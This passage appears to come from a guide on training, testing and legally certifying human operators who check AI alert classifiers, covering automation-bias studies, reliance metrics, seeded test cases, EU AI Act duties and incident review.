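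The first wrong output should come early, but not at the very start. An early false diagnosis made the Berlin students more careful, but people in the debugging exercise who saw the model's worst outputs at the start became less willing to accept its correct answers. Showing two correct outputs and then a wrong one is a compromise between these results. After that, the different kinds of case should come in random order so that trainees can't guess the answer from the sequence. No experiment has tested professional operators to compare such orders.

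### Feedback on each case

After each decision, the trainee should see what happened, which piece of evidence proves it, and whether the explanation pointed towards that evidence or away from it.

Ticking off which records a trainee opened is not enough to show that the trainee took in their contents. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to spot the error. They spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned people immediately after the mistake, and four of the five who had opened everything and still followed the aid couldn't report what they had seen.

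Trainees should write a few words on what each lookup showed and whether it fits the verdict, such as "inventory: scanner; doesn't fit". The instructor can then tell whether a trainee missed a lookup or made it without taking in the result, and correct that mistake. In the two-minute cases, trainees should say this aloud instead, because it is quicker.

Feedback should also be short, and one point per case is probably enough. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of students who used AI for data-science programming, advises giving novices less feedback and focusing instruction on evaluating the model's output.

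### Explaining the difference from the trainee's answer

That one point should address the mistake the trainee is likely to have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's choice, pilates. A contrastive explanation began with the point that many people would choose resistance training, then covered only the differences between the two: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

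To produce the contrast, the researchers trained a second model on ordinary people's choices to predict the most likely human answer. They compared the two sets of scores by intensity, goal and preference, and used GPT-4 to write up the differences. Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the AI's help and five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| Help received | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
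|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted answer than from an ordinary explanation. The gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question on a five-question test taken immediately afterwards. The comparison with the group that had no help is less trustworthy because the researchers removed low-scoring and repetitive participants only from the groups with AI help. They excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, which probably raised those groups' average scores.

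Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions. If the AI's answer is wrong, even a good contrast supports the wrong answer. In a course, the instructor already knows the correct answer, so the feedback can always contrast it with the likely mistake. For the login, it might read: "Most people escalate this because of the unknown name and the rare address. Scanners produce both, and the inventory lists this machine as a scanner."

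Operators can learn from similar past cases in much the same way. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) ran an image-classification experiment with 100 people and found that explanations by example can help people learn a task while they work with an AI. Those who learned more were better at knowing when to rely on themselves. Feedback on the login could include one earlier scanner alert and one real attack that looked almost the same.

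### When half the practice outputs are wrong

A trainee who has just worked through 40 outputs, 20 of them wrong, may conclude that the model is right only half the time. Suppose it is right 95% of the time at work. An analyst who is right 85% of the time alone, and who because of that belief sides with their own judgement in every disagreement, will be right 85% of the time, whereas accepting every output would have given 95%.

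Warning signs also change their meaning. Suppose a certain odd pattern of scores is three times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. In the practice set, an output with that pattern is wrong 75% of the time. At work, it is wrong about 14% of the time:

(3 × 5) / (3 × 5 + 95) = 15/110 ≈ 14%

The same pattern that justified rejecting an output in the classroom justifies only a further check on shift.

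Telling trainees the true rate is necessary, but it may not be enough. Reichenbach and colleagues told all the students in their experiment that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. One false diagnosis still cut trust sharply. Trust recovered slowly over many correct diagnoses, but did not reach the level of students who had seen no failure. The lower trust did little harm in that experiment. Students who had seen the failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Analysts with a queue of alerts may have less time for extra checks.

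The third session ends with 40 ordinary outputs, to correct the impression that errors are common. The instructor draws them at random from last month's alerts, once investigators have established which outputs were right, and tells trainees beforehand that about 95% of such outputs are right. On average two will be wrong, but about one set in eight will contain no errors, so trainees can't assume there are two to find. Afterwards, they see how many right outputs they rejected and how many wrong ones they accepted. If accuracy differs greatly between kinds of alert, trainees need the rate for each kind.

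This remedy follows from the arithmetic. No experiment has tested whether 40 ordinary outputs are enough to restore a sensible level of trust.

### Refreshers and new models

The benefit of experiencing a failure may fade quickly. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, results differed between people who encountered the final false diagnosis after five correct ones and people who encountered it after 20, but the overall result does not show this difference.

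| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Followed it, having seen an earlier failure | Followed it, having seen none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Nearly all of the advantage is in the first row. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and the numbers are tiny, so this may be chance. Even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, so these experiments give no basis for assuming that a course will still work after six months.

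Ordinary work may not refresh what analysts learned in the course. An analyst who handles 240 alerts a shift with a model that is 95% accurate sees about 12 wrong outputs, but may never find out which ones they were. A reasonable starting point is eight new cases every three months, two of each kind, with the same feedback as in the course. The centre can then adjust the interval based on how analysts do on seeded cases (test cases with known answers placed among real alerts).

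Operators need separate training for each new model, because people are slow to notice that their old expectations no longer apply. Some of the students in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* needed more than five failures to realise that they should adjust their picture of what the AI could do. An operator who was as slow to adjust on the job could miss more than five attacks first.

Before switching models, the centre should run all 40 practice cases through the new one. If it corrects 12 of the old model's 20 mistakes and makes three new ones, the instructor has to retire or relabel those 15 cases and find new failures to fill the gaps. Analysts need a short session on what has changed, followed by practice on the new mistakes. If only the explanation tool changes, the outputs stay the same, but an informative explanation may become a misleading one. Kalakoti and colleagues found that LIME and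 DeepLIFT gave opposite signs to the same feature of an alert, so a habit learned on one tool could mislead an analyst using the other.

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* argues that lessons about one particular AI go out of date so fast that teachers should concentrate on the ability to adjust to a new one. This is true of the failure list, which may last only until the next update, but analysts still need the current list to do their work. The habit of opening the record before accepting a verdict should remain useful after most updates, which is another reason to build the course around checks.

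### What else the money could buy

Courses take a long time to build, especially as software that responds to each learner. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) cites an estimate of 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of instruction with an established type of intelligent tutor. At that rate, a six-hour course would take 1,200 to 1,800 hours to build, and a new model could make much of it obsolete within months.

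A folder of cases and a senior analyst are enough for most centres. If each of the 40 cases takes three hours to find, verify and write up, preparing the set takes 120 hours. Twelve trainees spending six hours each add another 72 hours.

Suppose a programmer could instead put the inventory entry beside every internal address in 40 hours. If 60 alerts in a shift involve such an address and each lookup takes 20 seconds, the change saves 20 minutes per shift. It also helps analysts who missed the course or have forgotten it. In Lai and colleagues' experiments with hotel reviews, on-screen help improved decisions more than a tutorial did. The centre should fix the display first and spend course time on mistakes that analysts can't catch with a single lookup.

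It takes even less effort to add a line on the screen saying how well the model does on this kind of case. But *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that people who know in more detail how an AI performs tend to rely on it more in general. Where the model is weak, the line should therefore name something for the operator to check.

Better explanations are harder to obtain. Contrastive explanations taught people more about exercise but didn't reduce over-reliance, so they can't replace practice with wrong outputs. About half the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed didn't always want explanations or need better ones. Many needed access to other people, such as an engineer they trusted. Analysts might learn about new failures sooner from a weekly half-hour with whoever maintains the model than from any course.

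### Keeping the unaided skill

Every check in the course requires an analyst who can investigate the alert without the model. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. The operator has to take over when the automation fails, but has had less and less practice.

Buçinca and colleagues cite accountants who had used a system for managing fixed assets for years, and whose loss of skill became apparent only when the system was discontinued. In aviation, heads of training have warned of "cognitive erosion" from over-reliance on AI, according to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*. This is a concern rather than a finding, though it comes from people with professional experience of training crews.

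The damage may depend on how much work the system takes over. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the spacecraft aid. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. When the aid was switched off, only the students who had used the third version had failed to improve their manual control of the spacecraft with practice. The ability to diagnose faults did not decline in any group. The experiment lasted hours, so it can't rule out a slower loss in people who accept diagnoses for years.

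The Berlin students learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, and a security course should start the same way, with a few raw alerts and no model. Newly hired analysts may need weeks of this practice, since they have not yet learned to assess alerts unaided.

On shift, the centre could hide the model's output for one alert in 20, or 12 in a shift of 240, until the analyst has recorded a decision. If the analyst is right 85% of the time alone and the model 95%, never showing the output for those 12 alerts would add about one error per shift. Showing it afterwards and rechecking any disagreement should prevent some of these errors. The centre would also have a running record of how accurate each analyst is without help. If that accuracy starts to fall, the centre can hide the output more often while the analyst still has enough skill to rebuild.

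## Testing operators and meeting legal duties on competence

After a course, a centre has to find out whether its analysts can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The easiest measures are a satisfaction survey, a trust rating and an overall accuracy score, but analysts can do well on all three without this skill.

### Satisfaction, trust and accuracy

Operators may give a course a high satisfaction score only because they enjoyed it. Similarly, participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues performed best with the designs they liked least.

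Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In the paper's experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's verdict. About half also saw the words that LIME scored as most influential.

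| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Final answers correct | 54% | 56% |
| Switched to the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 30% | 39% |
| Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | 72% | 69% |

Trust and final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who saw the highlights made more use of correct advice, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights did more than make people accept advice in general, because both groups resisted wrong advice about equally often. This conclusion is too confident, since the data are also consistent with a drop in resistance of up to ten percentage points.

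Ranking analysts by overall accuracy can favour one who never checks the model's outputs. If the model is right on 95 of 100 alerts, an analyst who accepts every output scores 95%. A colleague who catches four of the five wrong outputs but also rejects six right ones scores 93%.

Researchers still use accuracy more than any other measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that had at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, and eight reported how often people agreed with the model, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people, so even the better measures have rarely been used with professionals.

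### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the model's right answer / all wrong first answers where the model was right

RSR = right first answers kept when the model was wrong / all right first answers where the model was wrong

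Both rates leave out cases where the person and the model agree from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person weighed the advice. An analyst who accepts every output has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who ignores the model has the reverse.

An examiner has to add wrong outputs to the alerts, because ordinary work alone contains too few to measure these rates. At a 5% error rate, 100 ordinary alerts contain about five wrong outputs, and roughly one such set in eight contains two or fewer. Finding 20 wrong outputs would take about 400 alerts, or more than 13 hours at two minutes each.

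Suppose a test has 60 new alerts, and the model is right on 40 and wrong on 20. The trainee labels each alert "attack" or "harmless", then sees the model's output and explanation and gives a final answer.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 30 cases, 29 correct at the end | 10 cases, 6 correct at the end |
| Model wrong | 15 cases, 11 correct at the end | 5 cases, 3 correct at the end |

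The same 60 decisions produce very different scores on the measures in common use.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Correct final answers / all cases | 49/60 = 82% |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the model / all cases | 41/60 = 68% |
| Switching | Changes to the model's answer / initial disagreements | 10/25 = 40% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final answers / initial disagreements | 17/25 = 68% |
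| RAIR | As defined above | 6/10 = 60% |
| RSR | As defined above | 11/15 = 73% |
| Right outputs accepted | Accepted / all right outputs | 35/40 = 88% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | Rejected / all wrong outputs | 14/20 = 70% |

Even "over-reliance" has several definitions. This trainee accepted 6 of the 20 wrong outputs, or 30%. If the examiner counts only the cases where the trainee gave up a right answer, the figure is 4 of 15, or 27%. Raees and Papangelis divide those four cases by all initial disagreements, which gives 4 of 25, or 16%. A manager who compares two vendors' training results should ask how each vendor calculated its figure.

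The differences also reflect a disagreement about what counts as relying on a model. Suppose a trainee's first answer is wrong, the model gives the same answer, and the trainee keeps it. Under the older definition this is over-reliance, because the trainee accepted a wrong output. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case, because the trainee would have been wrong without the model. The missed error matters to a hospital or security centre under either definition, so the examiner should report the two rates together with the share of wrong outputs that the trainee rejected.

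RAIR and RSR require analysts to answer before they see the model's output, and this can change the result. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people over-relied less when they decided first. If analysts see the output immediately on shift, a test in which they decide first will probably make them look more careful than they are. The examiner can run half the cases with the normal screen and, for that half, count only acceptances and rejections. A large difference between the halves would be a reason to change the screen.

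If trainees can escalate alerts, the test needs a third count, the number of alerts each trainee escalates. A trainee who escalated all 60 would never accept a wrong output but would pass all the work to someone else.

### Weight of advice and decision time

When the answer is a number, such as the chance of an attack, the examiner can measure how far the trainee moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

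If a trainee first puts the chance at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 90% and settles on 55%, the weight given to the model is (55 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the trainee ignored the model, and 1 means the trainee adopted its estimate. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2 in this example, so anyone who copies their formula should invert it.

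The measure is undefined when the trainee's first estimate equals the model's, and unstable when the two are close. It shows only how far someone moved, so the examiner should average it separately for good and bad advice. A trainee who averages 0.7 when the model is nearly right and 0.2 when it is far off is telling good advice from bad, while one who averages 0.5 for both is moving about halfway to the model's estimate regardless of its quality.

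Two simple calculations use decision time:

slowdown = median time on wrong outputs − median time on right outputs

pace = correct final answers / hours spent

A trainee who doesn't slow down may be opening records without taking them in, as some students in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiments seem to have done. Slowing down is only a hint that a trainee is taking the records in, because people also slow down when they're confused.

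Pace, measured in correct answers per hour, takes account of how long a trainee needs. The trainee above gets 49 answers right in two hours, or about 25 an hour. A more careful trainee who gets 54 right in three hours manages 18 an hour. The centre might still prefer the second trainee for serious alerts, but it couldn't see the trade-off between accuracy and speed from the accuracy scores alone. A time limit makes scores easier to compare, provided it matches the time analysts get on shift.

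### How much 20 wrong outputs can show

The trainee rejected 14 of 20 wrong outputs, but luck affects a score based on so few cases. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of long-run abilities that would fit the result:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the range is about 48% to 85%, so in the long run the trainee might catch just under half of such errors or as many as five in six. The RSR and RAIR are even less certain because they use fewer cases. The range is 48% to 89% for the RSR of 11 out of 15, and 31% to 83% for the RAIR of 6 out of 10.

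A pass mark of 70% on a test with 20 wrong outputs would misclassify many people. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 25% chance of passing, and someone who catches 80% has a 9% chance of failing. To reduce the margin of error to plus or minus ten points, the examiner would need about 80 wrong outputs. Including twice as many correct outputs would make the test last a full eight-hour shift.

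The short test is more useful for identifying very weak and very strong trainees. A trainee who catches half the errors in the long run has almost no chance of scoring 17 or more, and one who catches 80% has almost no chance of scoring 10 or fewer. The centre could pass everyone who scores at least 17, retrain everyone who scores 10 or fewer, and test the rest on more cases.

The pass mark also has to cover right outputs, because rejecting them does harm. Of 1,000 outputs at work, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. At the test rates, the trainee would catch 35 of the 50 errors but also reject 119 of the right outputs. If each rejection were final, accuracy would fall from the model's 95% to about 87%. The trainee's judgement would help only if accepting a wrong output did more than 3.4 times (119/35) as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is easily true when the wrong output misses an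 attack, but perhaps not when it is a routine false alarm.

### What trainees need to know before a test

An examiner can't fairly call a decision bad if the trainee had no way of working out a better one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply this principle to experiments. They ask whether a perfectly rational person who saw everything the participants see could work out the best decision. If not, the experiment can't show that the participants' judgement was at fault.

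To show that people's decisions are flawed, an experiment must make sure they know what might be true, what actions they can take, how the researchers will score each action, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. Past cases with known outcomes can supply the last of these. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

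Schemmer and colleagues ran a hotel-review experiment with a model that was normally 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They told participants roughly how the model worked but gave no figures on its performance. Participants seldom switched to the model's advice when it was right, which the researchers described as severe under-reliance. But participants were right about 55% of the time alone and the advice was right 50% of the time, so ignoring the advice was sensible. Participants who knew the 86% figure would have had good reason to follow the advice, and would have scored worse by doing so.

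Operators often don't know the error rate at work either, so a test that leaves it out may predict what they will do on shift. But it can't show whether their mistakes are their own fault or the fault of whoever failed to tell them the error rate.

Adding errors to a test, as to the practice cases, changes how likely an output with a warning sign is to be wrong. If an odd pattern of scores is three times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, an output with that pattern has a 14% chance of being wrong at work but a 60% chance in the 60-case test. A trainee who uses the error rate at work will accept the output, and one who knows about the added errors will reject it. Both are reasoning well, but the examiner would mark one of them wrong. The examiner should therefore tell trainees that a third of the test outputs are wrong. Alerts whose only warning sign is an odd pattern of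 scores also make poor test cases. Cases in which a lookup shows whether the output is right are better, because the best decision is the same at either error rate.

Trainees also need to know how errors are weighted, for example that a missed attack counts as much as 50 needless shutdowns. The examiner should then mark each decision against the best one available from the evidence. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a person who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes it worthwhile has still decided correctly if the day turns out dry.

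Asking trainees for a probability as well as a decision helps the instructor find the mistake. Suppose the threshold for disconnecting a machine is a 2% chance of an attack. A trainee who estimates the chance at 1% and disconnects the machine anyway has misused the threshold. If another trainee disconnects it because they estimate the chance at 40%, when the evidence supports 1%, they have misread the evidence. The two trainees need different lessons, although they made the same decision.

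### Fictional threats in real work

People behave differently in a test than near the end of a night shift, so airports test X-ray screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat or clears the bag, and displays a message that the threat was fictional or that the screener missed it.

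The method gives screeners practice as well as measuring their performance. Screeners might never see a real bomb, and people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Fictional threats make targets more common and give screeners immediate feedback, which ordinary bags seldom do.

Security centres could do something similar by placing seeded cases in the alert queue. Suppose each analyst gets two a shift for 60 shifts, one with a right output and one with a wrong one. At two minutes each, the two cases take four minutes of an eight-hour shift. An analyst who rejects 42 of the 60 wrong outputs again scores 70%, but the 95% interval narrows to between 57% and 80%. Adding one wrong output a shift barely changes the error rate, which avoids the main distortion of the classroom test.

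Seeded alerts are harder to make convincing than seeded X-ray images, because a screener sees one picture while a careful analyst will open the inventory and search the logs. If the seeded login appears only in the alert, the best analysts will recognise it as a test and careless ones will treat it as real. The centre therefore needs matching entries in every record an analyst might check. Replaying a past incident with new dates and addresses is probably the easiest way to produce them. X-ray screeners can also learn to recognise tests, either because the image library is small or because the software leaves traces.

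Seeded cases can also cause real harm. An analyst might disconnect the payroll server because of a fictional attack, or leave a real alert waiting while investigating the fictional one. Someone who has seen many tests might assume a real attack is another test. The software should intercept any action on a seeded case before it takes effect, reveal the test as soon as the analyst decides, and stop adding seeded cases when the queue is long. Analysts should be required to treat every alert as real until the software identifies it as a test.

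In a hospital, testing doctors by adding a fictional patient to the live queue could delay treatment for a real one. It would be safer to test them on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, in a separate session at normal working speed, though they would know they were taking a test.

Staff should know that seeded cases exist and what managers will do with the scores. If analysts can lose their jobs over a few misses, they will escalate anything that looks like a test. A centre gets results that better reflect normal work if it uses individual scores mainly to choose further training, and removes someone from a task only after enough cases to rule out bad luck.

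### What the EU AI Act requires

In Europe, some employers will also need evidence of competence for legal reasons. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "operator" for businesses such as the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. The deployer assigns "human oversight" to the analyst or doctor at the screen.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of literacy. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators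 justified the change by saying that a stringent duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small companies in particular.

The measures still have to reflect people's knowledge, experience and training, and the setting in which they use the system. A record of training designed for each role would probably satisfy Article 4, while a record that every employee watched the same short video would be weaker evidence. Article 4 doesn't require a test. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, which may make the expectations clearer.

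Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but apply only to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed them without changing their wording, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity, and the later one to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

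The alert classifier in a security centre will often fall outside both groups. According to an introductory paragraph in the original Act, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The centre still has duties under Article 4, but Article 26 may not require it to appoint competent overseers.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which prints the amended Act in full, sets out what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

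- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools available;
- decide not to use the output, or override it;
- intervene or stop the system.

A provider could support its case with trials in which typical users interpret outputs and override wrong ones at realistic speed. RSR and the share of wrong outputs rejected would be direct evidence about overriding. The requirement on awareness of automation bias is easier to meet formally, since a warning in the manual might be enough. But in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed, so a provider that wants users to catch such faults would also test their behaviour.

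For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as live facial recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for some policing, migration and border uses.

Article 13 helps with the fair test by requiring providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could change it. A hospital should treat the stated accuracy as a starting point and measure the error rate on its own patients. Providers must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't guarantee that every high-risk system comes with local explanations.

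Article 26 sets the central duty for employers. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It sets no exam, pass mark or number of training hours. A certificate of attendance would show training but would be weak evidence of competence, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course were still misled by planted errors. Results from testing operators on wrong outputs would be stronger evidence.

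Authority and support need separate evidence. A written rule that lets a nurse override the system without a manager's approval can show authority, and a rota that gives the nurse time to check can show support. A doctor who scores well on a test with three minutes per case hasn't shown competence at a job that allows 30 seconds.

Article 14 may apply only in part to some regulated products. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where existing product law gives equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 26 is not among those articles, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent people even if the manufacturer's design duties were limited.

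### Aviation's separate rules

Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the Act don't apply directly to high-risk AI in products that aviation law regulates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires new aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. Any specific duty to check a pilot's or controller's competence with AI therefore has to come from aviation law, which already has its own licensing and training system.

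The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its AI rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. The public could comment until March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

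EASA's most detailed account of what it might expect is the concept paper it has been developing alongside the rules. In Issue 02, which covers machine learning that assists or works with people, EASA asks designers to provide explanations that let users assess whether an output is appropriate, and to decide when to show them based on the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. This approach to timing fits the evidence on time pressure better than a general demand for more explanation. EASA also asks that training cover what users should do when the system reports low confidence or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

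Issue 02 is not binding, and its foreword describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA (2026) has since opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent. An absent user can't judge an explanation before the system acts, so testing operators can do little to make such a system safe.

None of these texts sets a pass mark, so the table gives the evidence that an inspector would probably find useful.

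| Rule | Who has to act | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Training records that show how the content fits each role |
| Article 14 | Provider | Trials in which typical users interpret, override and stop the system, including when it is wrong |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Named overseers, their training and test results, written authority to override, and enough time to check |
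| EASA's proposals, if adopted | Designer and the organisation using the system | Trials of explanations with pilots or controllers at realistic speed, and training in what to do when the system is unreliable |

Whichever rule applies, each test record should include the model version, the number of right and wrong outputs, the time limit, and the operator's results on each kind of output. If an update changes the model's mistakes, the employer needs to test operators again.

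## Reviewing the model's part in an incident

An operator who passes every test can still miss an attack. Suppose an intruder had taken over the vulnerability scanner and caused the failed login at 10:41. The operator had two minutes, found the scanner in the inventory and closed the alert. Three weeks later, the centre discovered that someone had stolen files, and an incident analyst had to work out what part the model and its explanation played.

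The analyst has days instead of minutes, and can rerun the model, interview people and call in engineers. McDermid and colleagues expect investigators to need explanations of both the whole model and the single output. The analyst also knows that the attack was real, which the operator did not know.

### Knowing how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After the theft, the operator's decision to close the alert looks like an obvious mistake, because the screen showed a model score of 0.90 and an explanation that highlighted an unrecognised name and a rare address.

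Among the centre's past alerts, the same score and top two features were far more common in harmless cases than in attacks. Before calling anything a warning sign, the analyst should count how often it appeared when nothing was wrong.

### Saving the evidence

Some of the evidence can change within hours, so the analyst should save it before anyone updates or restarts the system:

- the raw log line, and the feature values that the software passed to the model;
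- the model file, its version number, the alert threshold and other settings;
- the explanation as the operator saw it, including anything inside a folded menu;
- the explanation software, its reference data and its random seed;
- the inventory entry as it stood at 10:41, and a record of what the operator opened and when.

The log line alone isn't enough to reconstruct the model's input, because software often calculates features from other records. The address counted as rare at 10:41 because it had seldom contacted the server. If the intruder then used it hundreds of times, it is no longer rare, and a program that recalculates the feature today will give the model a different input.

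*Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022) proposes that AI systems carry a recorder like an aircraft's, which would store inputs, outputs and internal states where no interested party could alter them. EU law has a narrower rule for serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the usual deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days, or 10 if it may have caused a death. The provider can send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't need to rush the reruns to meet the deadline. Many security centres' alert classifiers fall outside these rules, but a centre can still forbid updates to its classifier until the analyst has a copy.

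### Rerunning the model and its explanation

The analyst runs a copy of the saved model on the saved input. If the output is no longer 0.90, the version, the input or a setting must have changed, and a new explanation would describe a different calculation. A matching output is some evidence that nothing has changed, but two versions can agree on one alert by chance. Comparing the versions on a few hundred stored alerts is a better check.

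The analyst generates a new explanation and compares it with the one on the operator's screen, which gave 0.50 to the unrecognised name and 0.30 to the rare address. These scores can differ between runs even if the model and the alert are the same.

Random sampling is one reason a SHAP tool's ranking of features can vary between runs. Suppose the tool estimated the scores for the two login features from ten random orders. A gets 0.30 whenever it comes first and 0.70 whenever it comes second. If A comes first in eight or more of the ten orders, which happens in about one run in 18, the tool ranks B above A. With the saved seed, the analyst can reproduce the scores the operator saw. Running the tool many times with other seeds shows whether those scores were typical.

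The tool uses reference data to fill in unrevealed features, so a change in that data can permanently reverse the ranking. The original reference logins had no unrecognised names or rare addresses. The ranking could have reversed if the vendor has since replaced them with recent failed logins, half of which have an unrecognised name and none of which have a rare address.

| Reference data | Base value | Score for A | Score for B | Output |
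|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Half have A, none have B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The name now gets a lower score because it is common in the comparison group. Both sets of scores are correct, but they come from comparing the alert with different groups of logins.

A model update causes a more serious problem. If the new version scores the alert at 0.35, the analyst learns that the centre would no longer raise it, but not why the old version did.

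| Result of the rerun | Likely reason | What the analyst may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Different output | Different model, input or settings | Nothing yet about the original output |
| Same output, scores vary between runs | Random sampling | The typical scores and their spread; if the ranking often flips, neither feature was clearly the main reason |
| Same output, steady scores that differ from the screen | Changed reference data or explanation software | How the model treats the alert under the new comparison |
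| Same output and scores | Successful reproduction | The saved record is probably sound, but the explanation may still be unfaithful |

The saved screen is the only evidence of what the operator read, even after the explanation is rerun. A rerun with more samples may describe the model better, but it would be unfair to criticise the operator for missing a factor that the saved screen didn't show.

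### Changing the input

The analyst tests whether a highlighted factor affected the output by changing it in a copy of the input. Replacing either the unrecognised name or the rare address lowers the login model's score below the alert threshold of 0.50, so the alert depended on both features.

Courts use similar reasoning. Padovan and colleagues describe the "but-for" test, under which an event is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The test can fail when there are several sufficient causes, such as two redundant features that would each trigger the alert alone. Courts can then ask whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Both features count as causes under this standard. The analyst can apply it by removing features together as well as one at a time, and should check that the altered records resemble real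 logins.

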